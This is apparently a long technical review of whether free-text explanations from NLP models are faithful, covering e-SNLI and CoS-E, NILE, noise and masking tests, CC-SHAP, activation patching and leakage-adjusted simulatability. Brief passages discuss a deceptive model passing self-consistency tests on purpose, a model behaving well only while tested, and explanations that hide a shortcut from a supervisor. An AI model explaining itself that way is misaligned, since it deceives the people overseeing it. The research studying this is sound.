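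The first network could, in principle, start explaining before it has inferred the label. A model that writes word by word could state a relevant fact while the label is still undecided, and that fact could then settle it, as someone doing long multiplication on paper finds the product by writing out the steps. But e-SNLI explanations are short, and their first words often indicate the label. A sentence that begins "Just because" is going to end in neutral, so a model that starts this way has in effect chosen. Longer written reasoning leaves more room for the text to determine the answer, which is one reason why the objection that the label must come first may not apply equally to later models trained on such reasoning.

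### When the explanation isn't enough

Pipelines assume that the explanation alone contains enough to give the answer, which researchers call the sufficiency assumption. This is reasonable when the explanation is a passage picked out of a document, and people can often answer from such a passage. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the assumption on free-text explanations. They trained a T5 model to answer from gold explanations without the input, then gave it explanations from three sources: crowd workers, the first half of a pipeline, and a joint model that writes a label and then an explanation. They also trained a model that sees both the gold explanation and the input.

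| Dataset | Gold explanations | Pipeline explanations | Joint-model explanations | Gold explanations plus input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 89.11% | 90.52% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84% | 53.47% | 62.00% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63% | 45.45% | 53.15% | 80.84% |

Giving the model the input along with the gold explanation raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on v1.11. The e-SNLI explanations are nearly sufficient on their own because the instructions asked workers to make them self-contained. CoS-E explanations complement the question, so a model that sees "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and three choices, but no question, is doing a different task from the original. Part of the gain on v1.11 probably comes from uninformative explanations, such as "health complications" for a question about printers. A model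 that sees the question can ignore such an explanation, while a model that doesn't has only the explanation and the answer choices to use.

On CoS-E, the pipeline's explanations were about eight points less useful than the joint model's. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to the first half of the pipeline, which has to infer the label implicitly but is never trained on labels. Their account agrees with Kumar and Talukdar's objection and adds that this implicit inference can be poor.

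The joint model answers first, so its explanations can't have influenced its answers. Yet they scored higher in this test than the pipeline's explanations, which do determine the answer. The joint model's own accuracy was 90.81% on e-SNLI, 64.84% on CoS-E v1.0 and 55.61% on CoS-E v1.11, and a model that saw only its explanations came within three points of it each time. The most likely reading is that the explanations mostly revealed a label the joint model had already chosen, as in "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do." A second model can therefore recover the answer from an explanation that didn't help the first model reach it.

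Pipelines also perform worse. On both versions of CoS-E, the pipeline's accuracy (the figure in the table for its own explanations) is about 16 points below that of a single T5 model that has half as many parameters and only gives an answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that pipelines aren't an ideal approach to tasks of this kind, even though they are usually described as "faithful by construction".

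### Leaving the question in view

Rajani and colleagues had already avoided the sufficiency problem by giving the second model the question. In their system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), GPT, an early OpenAI language model, writes an explanation. BERT, a Google model suited to classification, then receives the question, the explanation and one choice, and scores that choice. In the order they call reasoning, GPT's prompt is the question and choices followed by "commonsense says". In the order they call rationalization, the prompt also includes the answer and ends with "because" instead.

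Explaining before answering raised accuracy on the development set of CommonsenseQA v1.0 from 63.8%, for BERT without explanations, to 72.6%. On the harder v1.11, which has five choices, test accuracy was 55.7% with explanations and 56.7% without. Rajani and colleagues also credit rationalization, in which the explanation is written after the answer, with a 6% gain over the best earlier model. They give no table for this gain, and it is hard to see how an explanation could improve an answer that was already chosen. The figure may come from a version of BERT they trained with human explanations next to the questions, which scored 60.2% on the v1.0 test set, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier model.

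The model wrote much the same explanation whether it explained before or after answering. For a question about where someone put food for a long hike, it wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" before the answer and "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies" after it. Rajani and colleagues report that the two explanations were often identical, or differed only in word order or in which choice they named. People who saw an explanation without the question could guess the answer 42% of the time with either order, compared with 52% for explanations written by people. When a model writes nearly the same sentence whether or not it has seen the answer, the order is weak evidence of whether the sentence served as reasoning.

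BERT did make some use of the explanations. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 items to be misleading, BERT's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% it reached with no explanation. In other cases, BERT did not follow a clear explanation. For a question about where to keep spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT did not choose "dresser drawers".

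Kunz and colleagues studied this design more closely. They point out that it isn't inherently faithful, since the input can still affect the answer without going through the explanation. Their experiments show that the second model's training largely determines how much its answer depends on the explanation, even though the explanation always comes first. On ECQA, a BERT classifier trained with gold explanations scored 94.5% when it was also tested with them. With explanations written by GPT-2, it fell to 25.3%, which is below the 33.8% of a classifier with no explanations and not far above the 20% expected from guessing. It had learned to rely on explanations that always pointed to the right answer. When they trained this classifier further on GPT-2's explanations, it reached 46.0%, apparently because it had learned which parts of them to rely on.

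The classifier can also rely on an explanation in ways a reader wouldn't recognize. Kunz and colleagues compared two GPT-2 generators, one trained only to explain and the other trained to label as well. Human raters found a valid line of reasoning in 28.5% of the first generator's ECQA explanations and 10.7% of the second's, but the classifier did about equally well with either (46.0% and 46.8%). One question is about how an archaeologist feels when he looks at artifacts he knows are fake, and "painful memories" is a wrong choice. The second generator wrote that a person who fears embarrassment "is called a bad person". Kunz and colleagues suggest that words like "embarrassed" and "fear" may help by hinting at the other choices, in which case the explanation affects the answer through its word choice rather than through what it states.

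### NILE

NILE, the system that Kumar and Talukdar propose, is meant to make the second model use what an explanation says. Instead of one explanation for the label that the first model has privately settled on, it produces an explanation for every label and chooses among them. It works in two steps:

1. Three copies of GPT-2 each learn from the explanations of a single label. Given a new pair, each copy writes an explanation as if its own label were correct.
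2. A RoBERTa model receives the pair and the three explanations and gives each label a score. The label with the highest score is the answer, and its explanation becomes the explanation of the answer.

For the guitar item, three invented explanations might be "Playing the guitar is a way of sleeping", "A man on a stage may or may not be sleeping" and "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep". No copy of GPT-2 has to work out the right label to write its explanation, which removes the first part of the objection. The answer should then depend on which of the three explanations is sound.

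Kumar and Talukdar tried three ways of scoring. The independent version scores each explanation separately. The aggregate version also counts evidence against a label, so that "A dog is a cat", offered to support entailment, becomes evidence for contradiction. The append version joins all three explanations into one text and scores the labels from that.

The second part of the objection still applies, because the form of each explanation shows which label it is for. RoBERTa could recognize the third sentence as a contradiction-type explanation, check whether the pair is a contradiction, and score accordingly, without using the sentence's content. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added negative examples to the training. For each pair, the explanation written for the correct label has to score higher than explanations of the same type taken at random from other pairs. For example, "Nobody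 can play the guitar while asleep" might have to score higher than "A person cannot swim and drive at the same time," and because the two have the same form, RoBERTa has to use their content to tell which is right.

They then tested the trained systems on the development set by removing the explanations, removing the pair, or replacing each explanation with a random one of the same type from another pair.

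| Version | Pair and explanations | Pair only | Explanations only | Explanations from other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no negative examples | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Aggregate, no negative examples | 91.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| Append, no negative examples | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Independent, with negative examples | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| Aggregate, with negative examples | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

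The append version lost half a point of accuracy without explanations, so it was hardly using them. Without explanations, the independent and aggregate versions give the three labels indistinguishable scores, so their accuracy falls to 33.8%, which is what guessing gives. This failure follows from their architecture and isn't evidence that they use the explanations well.

In the last column, where the explanations came from entirely different pairs, the systems without negative examples still scored 88% or higher. They were using the form of the explanations, as Kumar and Talukdar had feared. With negative examples, the same replacement reduced accuracy to about chance. Judged by sufficiency, the systems without negative examples would have wrongly looked more faithful, because they did much better from explanations alone.

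This is good evidence that the repaired system's answers depend on whether an explanation fits its pair, but not yet that they depend on the reason given. All the negative examples come from other pairs, so RoBERTa could reject them because they mention swimming or driving and the pair doesn't. GPT-2's three explanations for the pair itself would all pass this check, and RoBERTa could then choose between them from the premise and hypothesis, as before. The replacement probe can't detect this, because it also uses explanations from other pairs. A harder probe would keep the subject but make the reason wrong, for example with "Guitars are made of wood, so the man cannot be asleep." Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases could remain after their fix, and they see NILE's main advantage as making such biases easy to test for.

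NILE is nearly as accurate as the answer-first system on the SNLI test set, scoring between 90.7% and 90.9% compared with 91.5%. The difference is larger on MNLI, a collection of inference problems from more varied kinds of writing, which none of the systems had trained on. The answer-first system scored 79.3% on MNLI, NILE about 73% and the explain-first pipeline 56.1%.

### One model, two orders

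When one network writes both the label and the explanation, researchers can reverse their order by rearranging the training text, which leaves fewer other differences between the models being compared. Schuff, Yang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 on e-SNLI in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021). The label-first model got 89.70% of the labels right and the explanation-first model 87.89%. Explaining first also lowered the explanations' BLEU score against the gold explanations from 26.90 to 21.70, though BLEU is a crude measure of quality. The better explanations in the 2018 experiment may therefore have come from attention and model selection more than from the order.

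Schuff and colleagues also ran both models on stress tests, which include misspelled words, antonyms and irrelevant additions. The model that explains first got 52.74% correct overall, against 59.28% for the other model, and did better only on numerical reasoning, where both did poorly. If writing an explanation first had made the model reason more carefully, it might have scored higher on these tests.

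The newer evidence on order comes from prompting models, without fine-tuning them on explanations. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both since superseded, to label documents and support each label with evidence from the text. Whether GPT-4 answered before or after giving evidence significantly affected its accuracy on three of five datasets, and answering first was mostly better. The order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. If a model answers just as well before giving its evidence, it apparently doesn't need to write the evidence down to answer, at least on these tasks.

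*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* ran its 75 models in both orders and found that label probabilities tend to be closer to 0 or 1 when the explanation comes first. This happens because the model conditions its answer on the explanation it has just written, which has largely determined the label. The answer does therefore depend on the explanation, but one would also expect this result if, as Kumar and Talukdar object, the model makes its decision while writing the explanation.

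### What the order guarantees

Answering first rules out causal faithfulness and leaves explanatory faithfulness open.

If the second model sees only the explanation and not the input, it must answer from the explanation. For a free-text pipeline, "faithful by construction" can mean only this. It doesn't guarantee that the explanation reflects how the first model processed the input, and the second model may be responding only to a stock phrase in the explanation. If the input stays visible, or one network writes both parts, explaining first only makes it possible for the explanation to affect the answer. Finding out whether it did requires changing the explanation and seeing whether the answer changes, as in the experiments with misleading and replaced explanations.

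None of these designs ensures that the explanation includes what influenced the model. A model that relies on a shortcut can write a reasonable-sounding explanation that omits it, whether it explains before or after answering, and a supervisor who reads the explanation will miss the shortcut.

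## Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same information?

Shared parameters don't guarantee that a model's answer and explanation come from the same processing of the input. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the degree to which the two depend on the same information inside the model, which they call label–rationale association. They ran two tests on T5-Base (220 million parameters) after fine-tuning it in the WT5 format on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

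Association is necessary for faithfulness because an explanation with no link to whatever produced the answer could be accurate only by luck. It isn't sufficient, because an explanation can share a cause with the answer and still misdescribe that cause, as can happen with the word "sleeping" in the guitar example. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat their tests as a sanity check.

### Adding noise to the input

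T5 first turns each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers. In the robustness equivalence test, Wiegreffe and colleagues add Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every embedding while the trained model is answering. A higher variance distorts the embeddings more.

For the labels, they count how many flip, meaning that they differ from what the model output without noise, and they also track accuracy. Explanations need a different measure, because a reworded explanation may be just as good. The researchers therefore trained two more T5 models to act as readers. One answers from the question alone and the other from the question together with an explanation. The explanation quality score is the difference between them:

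$$\text{quality} = \text{accuracy}(\text{question and explanation}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{question alone})$$

Both accuracies are measured against the gold labels. On CoS-E v1.0, human explanations raise the reader's accuracy from 69.16% to 90.42%, for a score of 21.26. The self-rationalizing model's explanations score −6.21 even without noise, so they lower the reader's accuracy.

At any noise level, the label and the explanation can each be stable or unstable. If both are stable or both are unstable, the result is consistent with association. If only one is stable, the researchers conclude that the two can't be strongly associated.

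On CoS-E v1.0, both outputs were stable up to a variance of 15 and both had broken at 20. The largest drop in label accuracy came between those two levels, and the quality score reached its lowest point at 20. The hamburger question follows the same pattern:

| Variance | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | have fun | A claim that having fun is people's only aim |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
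| 15 | have fun | The same claim as at variance 0, with "while eating a hamburger with friends" added |
| 20 | Fragments of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 25 | None | "is the only thing that is", then a row of quotation marks |
| 30 | None | "a indigestion:" over and over |
| 35 | None | The letter "a" and a row of punctuation |

Beyond a variance of 20, the quality score rises again, although the explanations keep getting worse. The reader probably ignores complete nonsense, such as a row of punctuation, and answers from the question alone, which brings the score back toward zero. An explanation like "indigestion" still points to one of the choices, though a wrong one. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore count every explanation past the lowest point as unstable. They also found an association on CoS-E v1.11 and on e-SNLI, where most labels changed between variances of 15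 and 30.

### Removing the words that matter

Their other test, feature importance agreement, asks whether the words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. It measures importance with gradients, which show how much a tiny change to an input token's embedding would change the model's score for an output token. If $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$ and $\ell_k$ is the score of output token $k$ before the model converts scores to probabilities, the two importances are

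$$a_{\text{label}}(x_i) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{L}} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1 \qquad a_{\text{expl}}(x_i) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{R}} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ contains the output positions of the label and $\mathcal{R}$ those of the explanation. The double bars with a 1 mean adding up the absolute values of the numbers in the gradient. The test then has four steps:

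1. Rank the tokens of every item by one of the two importances.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% in both the training data and the test data.
3. Train a new model on the masked data. Without this step, the model might fail only because it had never seen inputs with so many gaps.
4. Measure the other output. If the masked tokens mattered for the explanation, measure label accuracy, and if they mattered for the label, measure explanation quality. Compare the result with masking the same share of tokens at random.

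Masking the tokens that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the tokens that mattered for the label. Masking the tokens that mattered for the label also damaged the explanations more than random masking did. Both effects appeared on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues had set a lenient standard, under which a notable difference from random masking in either direction was enough to report agreement in that direction.

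Individual examples can be less clear. For the hamburger question, importance for the label is concentrated on the words "have fun", while importance for the explanation is spread over the whole input, with peaks on words such as "trying". The ranking of tokens also depends on the formula used to measure importance. A common variant that multiplies the gradient by the embedding did about equally well in the researchers' reliability checks, but on average the two versions shared only 17% of the tokens in their top 10%.

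*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) repeated both tests on a different self-rationalizing model, which also draws on snippets of commonsense knowledge. The model passed on every dataset. This extends the finding beyond T5, but neither paper shows a model failing, so it's unclear how disconnected the answer and explanation would have to be for a model to fail.

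### Would unconnected outputs pass too?

Heavy noise may break any two outputs of the same encoder, even if they are unrelated. At a variance of 20, the model stops doing the task rather than just giving a worse answer to the hamburger question, and this ruins both the label and the explanation. Label accuracy eventually falls to 0%, well below guessing, because the model no longer writes the marker "explanation:" and the researchers can't tell where the label ends.

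Another of their examples shows the problem more clearly. The question is what a computer might cause for someone using it to talk to their granddaughter. The model answered "stress" instead of the correct "happiness" and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter", which is no reason for stress. Both outputs remained stable up to a variance of 15 and broke down at 20, so this pair passes the test as well as the hamburger pair does.

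Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found direct evidence that Gaussian noise does this kind of damage. They had a small Gemma 2 model from Google judge whether a statement was illogical. When they replaced a few words so that the statement made sense, the probabilities of the two answers swapped, as they should. When they added noise instead, the model gave both answers similar probabilities. The noise had damaged the model's ability to do the task as well as removing the relevant information.

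A good control would apply the same noise to two separately fine-tuned T5 models, one that only answers and one that only explains. These models share no fine-tuned parameters, so if their performance also collapsed at noise variances between 15 and 20, the joint model's simultaneous collapse would be weak evidence that its answers and explanations depend on the same information. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already trained both kinds of model for their pipeline comparison, but they don't report this test, and nobody else seems to have published it. Checking individual items under moderate noise would also help, since answer and explanation performance can fall at the same variance even if different items are failing.

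The explanation also comes after the label in the same output, so the model can read the label while explaining it. In a question about where a man would have air conditioning installed, the answer was "house" at low noise. At a noise variance of 20, it changed to "movie theatre", with the explanation "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie". The explanation changed with the label, which looks like association, but the model could have based the new explanation on the written words "movie theatre", without access to what made it choose them.

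This also affects half of the masking test. Masking the words that the label needs produces more wrong labels, and explanations of wrong labels get low quality scores. The other half, in which masking the words that the explanation needs lowers label accuracy, is better evidence because the label comes first and can't depend on the explanation. But its baseline is weak, because random masking often removes words like "the", while the words that matter for an explanation will tend to be content words, which any model would need to answer. Step 3 also trains a new model, so the result partly shows which words are useful for the task rather than which ones the original model used. Masking the words that a separately trained explainer relies on would show how much of the effect comes from the task alone, but this control, too, appears not to have been run.

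One could test how much reading the label contributes by training an explainer that receives only the question and another model's label, then putting the pair through both tests. If the pair passed, the tests would be detecting little more than the written label. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2023) came closest to this with e-UG, a model that answers questions about images in one module and writes explanations in another. It compared explainers that received only the question and the predicted label with explainers whose redundant inputs were removed, so that they had to rely on the answering module's internal features. It measured the similarity between the parts of the input that mattered for the answer and those that mattered for the explanation. Relying on the internal features should have raised the similarity, but it did so only for the text in e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI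 with images. It did not for the images in that dataset, or for the text or images in a second one. The measure therefore detected a known difference in the explainers' inputs in only one of four comparisons. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison with noise or masking on T5.

Another problem is that the quality score uses the gold labels instead of the model's own answers. Suppose noise cuts a model's accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 to 40%, but every explanation still argues clearly for the answer the model gave. A reader who follows the explanations also gets 40% right, compared with about 69% from the question alone, so the score falls to −29. This drop comes entirely from the worse answers, so the accuracy and quality curves would fall together even if noise didn't affect the model's ability to explain.

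The published scores without noise suggest that this matters in practice. If the reader always adopted the self-rationalizing model's answer, the quality score would be that model's accuracy minus the question-only reader's accuracy. That difference is −0.14 on e-SNLI (the actual score was −0.86), −4.32 on CoS-E v1.0 (actual −6.21) and −6.14 on CoS-E v1.11 (actual −6.06).

The fix is to score explanations by how well they predict the model's own answer, which is what simulatability usually means. Wiegreffe and colleagues say they didn't do this because the model's outputs under heavy noise were too garbled to contain an answer that a reader could predict. They acknowledge that their score doesn't separate bad explanations from bad answers, and they leave a better version to future work. One could still use the usual version at noise levels where the model writes a recognizable label, which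 are the more interesting levels.

### Comparing contributions with CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, were surprised that T5 passed. They suspected that the result came from loose similarity thresholds and from design choices that the earlier study had neither justified nor varied. Their measure, CC-SHAP, also compares what matters for the answer with what matters for the explanation, but it needs no noise, retraining or quality score.

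It relies on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the $N$ input tokens and the payout is the probability of an output token. The contribution of input token $j$ is the change in that probability when $j$ joins a subset $S$ of the other tokens, averaged over all subsets:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[\mathrm{val}(S \cup \{j\}) - \mathrm{val}(S)\bigr]$$

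The number of subsets doubles with each additional token, so the method uses only a sample of them. It divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions, then averages over the output tokens. This gives one list of numbers for the answer and another for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

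In an invented example, the words "man", "guitar" and "sleeping" contribute 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 to the answer "contradiction", and 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 to the explanation about playing the guitar while asleep. This gives a CC-SHAP score of 0.67. If the model instead wrote "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'" and the contributions matched those for the answer, the score would be 1. So CC-SHAP can, in principle, detect a model that chooses its label from one word and uses the premise only to write the explanation.

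However, CC-SHAP doesn't account for what the explanation means. "The word 'sleeping' decided it" and "The word 'sleeping' played no part" could depend on the input in nearly the same way and get nearly the same score. An honest explanation may also have to use input words that had no effect on the answer, if only to make a readable sentence.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks, using 100 examples from each. These were general models from 2019 to 2023, prompted to explain themselves rather than fine-tuned on human explanations. When the explanation came after the answer, average scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.26. On e-SNLI, for example, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version 0.13. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions, but the Falcon models showed no such pattern. Model size made no clear difference. Going by these scores,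 the models mostly used the input in quite different ways when answering and when explaining.

Later work gives reasons for caution about such scores. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* checked CC-SHAP on models that had been given altered facts. For example, one version of a model is given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer, so both answer that she is not a singer. For the first version, a good measure should score the researcher explanation higher than the lawyer explanation. CC-SHAP picked the right explanation between 47% and 56% of the time on fact-checking, object counting and multi-step reasoning, where chance is 50%. On analogies, it was right 90% of the time with one of the two models tested and 35% with the other, but altering the facts worked least reliably on that task. CC-SHAP was still the best of the measures tested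 for explanations that follow the answer.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, with over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama 3 models. They replaced Shapley values with two methods that need less computation. LIME masks words at random and fits a simple linear model to the effects, and layer integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then ranked tokens by their importance to the answer and to the explanation, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation whose maximum is 1.

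On ECQA, the larger model's average correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. The average was nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers (0.19 and 0.18 with LIME), so the model wasn't noticeably more likely to base its answer and explanation on the same words when the answer was right. The scores do sometimes make sense. For one question, the smaller model chose "windy", mainly because of the words "sails" and "windy". An explanation that wind fills sails scored 0.25, while one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08.

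LIME and integrated gradients often rank different explanations first. When Admoni and colleagues used each method to rank five explanations of each answer, the two methods had the same top choice about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Choosing at random among five explanations would produce the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Whether an explanation uses the same information as its answer therefore depends heavily on how one measures use.

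### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that no existing test measures faithfulness, because the tests check only whether a model's outputs fit together. A model could pass while producing its answer and its explanation through unrelated internal pathways, and a deceptive model could pass on purpose. They compare such testing to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may keep a false story straight for hours. They want something closer to a lie detector, which picks up internal signs that are hard to suppress. Until such a test exists, they say, "self-consistency is all we can get", including from their own measure, CC-SHAP.

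Their evidence is that the tests give conflicting results. Depending on the test, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations on e-SNLI counted as faithful. GPT-2 scored 0% or 100% on the chain-of-thought tests because its answers hardly changed however the researchers altered the text.

Disagreement between these tests is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Some measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning and others measure whether the explanation mentions an inserted word, so a model can easily do well on one kind and badly on the other. If the definition of faithfulness is incomplete, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, the tests can also disagree even when they all measure faithfulness.

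Siegel and colleagues reply that interventions on the input do reveal what a model's answer depends on, and that looking inside the model doesn't guarantee a robust test either. This seems right up to a point. If inserting a word changes the answer, the word mattered, whatever the weights look like, and an explanation that leaves it out has omitted a cause. The objection has more force when an explanation passes the test, because many mechanisms could produce that result. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, and behavioral evidence is what one needs under that definition. Someone worried about a model that behaves well only while people are testing it will want evidence beyond its behavior in tests.

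### Tests that look inside the model

Yeo and colleagues tried to supply the missing evidence with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run to another. They run the model on a normal input, then on a version with a few words replaced so that the right answer changes. They repeat the second run many times, each time copying in the state from the normal run at one token and one layer, and record how much this restores the original output. This gives a map of where in the network the relevant information affected the output. Their measure, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity between the answer's map and the explanation's map.

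They applied it to six Gemma 2 models, with 100 examples from each of three datasets. These are the results on CoS-E, next to CC-SHAP scores for the same models:

| Gemma 2 model | Causal Faithfulness | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 2B chat | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 9B | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 9B chat | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 27B | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 27B chat | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The 9B chat model does best on both measures, but the 27B chat model comes second on one and last on the other. Five of the six CC-SHAP scores are higher than any that Parcalabescu and Frank reported for explanations given after the answer, and the highest is more than three times their maximum of 0.26. The models and prompts differ between the studies, but a gap that large suggests that absolute scores aren't comparable across studies.

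Yeo and colleagues argue that patching is more trustworthy than Shapley values because Shapley values depend on inputs with arbitrary words missing, which a model never normally sees. When they swapped the words that made a statement illogical, patching rated those words as more important than the rest in nearly 95% of cases, while Shapley values did so for only 12% of the altered statements. The comparison favors patching, though, because patching measures the effect of that same swap and is almost certain to find it at the swapped words. The explanations also still follow a written answer, so the two maps could look alike partly because the model can read the answer it is explaining.

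*NeuroFaith* (2025) extracts the concepts that an explanation mentions, then checks the model's hidden states for each one. One version tests whether the concept can be decoded from those states, and a stricter version tests whether it influences the answer. The score is the share of mentioned concepts that pass. In the guitar example, the weaker version could give a full score to a model whose hidden states encode the guitar but whose answer doesn't depend on it, while the stricter version should detect this. But neither version lowers the score for omitted causes, so an explanation that names one minor influence and leaves out the decisive one can still score 100%.

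## Do the explanations help an observer predict the model's answers?

Another way to test an explanation is to show it to an observer, who may be a person or a second model, and ask what the first model answered. If the explanation describes how the model decided, the observer should predict the answer better with it than without it. This benefit is called simulatability. Write $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer and $\hat{e}$ for its explanation. The gain is then

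$$\text{acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) - \text{acc}(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

where each term is the share of answers that the observer predicts correctly from what stands after the bar. Unlike the quality score in the noise test of Wiegreffe and colleagues, this measure asks for the model's own answer, even when it is wrong.

### Explanations that give the answer away

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to free-text explanations and found that they can give away the model's answer. One CommonsenseQA question says that John found his old water hose near his car and asks where he found it. A T5 model explained its answer with "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." An observer can tell from this that the model answered "garage", but not why. This problem, called label leakage, makes raw observer accuracy misleading, because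 accuracy can reach nearly 100% if the model's explanations just restate its answers.

Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Their T5 observer could do this for about 85% of human explanations on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. The researchers don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. For example, the explanation "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep" reveals the label "contradiction" and is also a reason for it.

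The estimate is rough. An observer that guesses among three choices will be right a third of the time, so some explanations count as leaking by chance. The observer also misses leaks, since three of the researchers, doing the same task by hand, could tell the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had marked as not leaking.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) measures the gain separately for leaking and nonleaking explanations, then averages the two results with equal weight. Let $k_i$ be 1 if explanation $i$ leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the sizes of the two groups. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the observer's prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

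$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \bigl( \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i] \bigr) \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

In an invented case, a model gives 100 answers, and 80 of its explanations leak.

| Explanations | Answers | Observer right without explanation | Observer right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
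| Leaking | 80 | 70 | 78 | +10 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 9 | −15 points |
| All | 100 | 82 | 87 | +5 points |

The raw gain is +5 points, but LAS is (10 − 15) / 2 = −2.5. The explanations that didn't reveal the answer made the observer worse at predicting it, but there were too few of them to make the raw gain negative.

Human explanations can mislead in this way too. One question asks when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The crowd worker's explanation was "being able to use", which is the text of a wrong choice. The T5 observer predicted the answer correctly without this explanation and incorrectly with it.

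Giving the leaking and nonleaking groups equal weight means that a few odd items in the smaller group can move the score. In the invented case, each nonleaking explanation counts four times as much as a leaking one. If 97% leak, as on e-SNLI, it counts about 32 times as much.

The adjustment is also partial. Within the leaking group, LAS still rises whenever an explanation that states the answer corrects the observer's wrong guess. All eight extra correct predictions in the invented case could come from sentences like the one about the garage. If every explanation leaked, the nonleaking group would be empty and LAS would be undefined. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage can overwhelm the averaging, and *RORA* (2024) says LAS remains vulnerable to restated or paraphrased labels. RORA finds the words in an explanation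 that probably leak the answer, creates extra training examples with those words edited, and trains an observer that doesn't rely on them.

### Four T5 designs

Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare four ways of producing explanations, all built from T5-Base and trained on human explanations. In the two multi-task (MT) designs, one T5 learns both to answer and to explain, and a word at the start of the input sets which task it does. In the two serial-task (ST) designs, one T5 writes explanations, and a second T5 uses them and the input to choose an answer. The reasoning (RE) version of each design generates explanations from the input alone, while the rationalizing (RA) version also uses an answer.

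ST-RE is Rajani and colleagues' CAGE system, rebuilt with T5. ST-RA works much like NILE, generating an explanation for every possible answer. MT-RA follows Camburu and colleagues' answer-first model and is the closest of the four to WT5.

The observer was another T5-Base, trained to predict the model's answers. During training, the researchers randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the same observer could predict from either one or both. Without this step, the observer relied too heavily on explanations and did badly when it had only the input.

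| Source of explanations | LAS, CommonsenseQA | LAS, SNLI | Observer accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Observer accuracy, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11% | 98.36% |
| ST-RA | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53% | 99.84% |
| ST-RE | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21% | 93.87% |
| MT-RA | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31% | 99.97% |
| MT-RE | −7.07 ± 3.59 | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05% | 93.72% |

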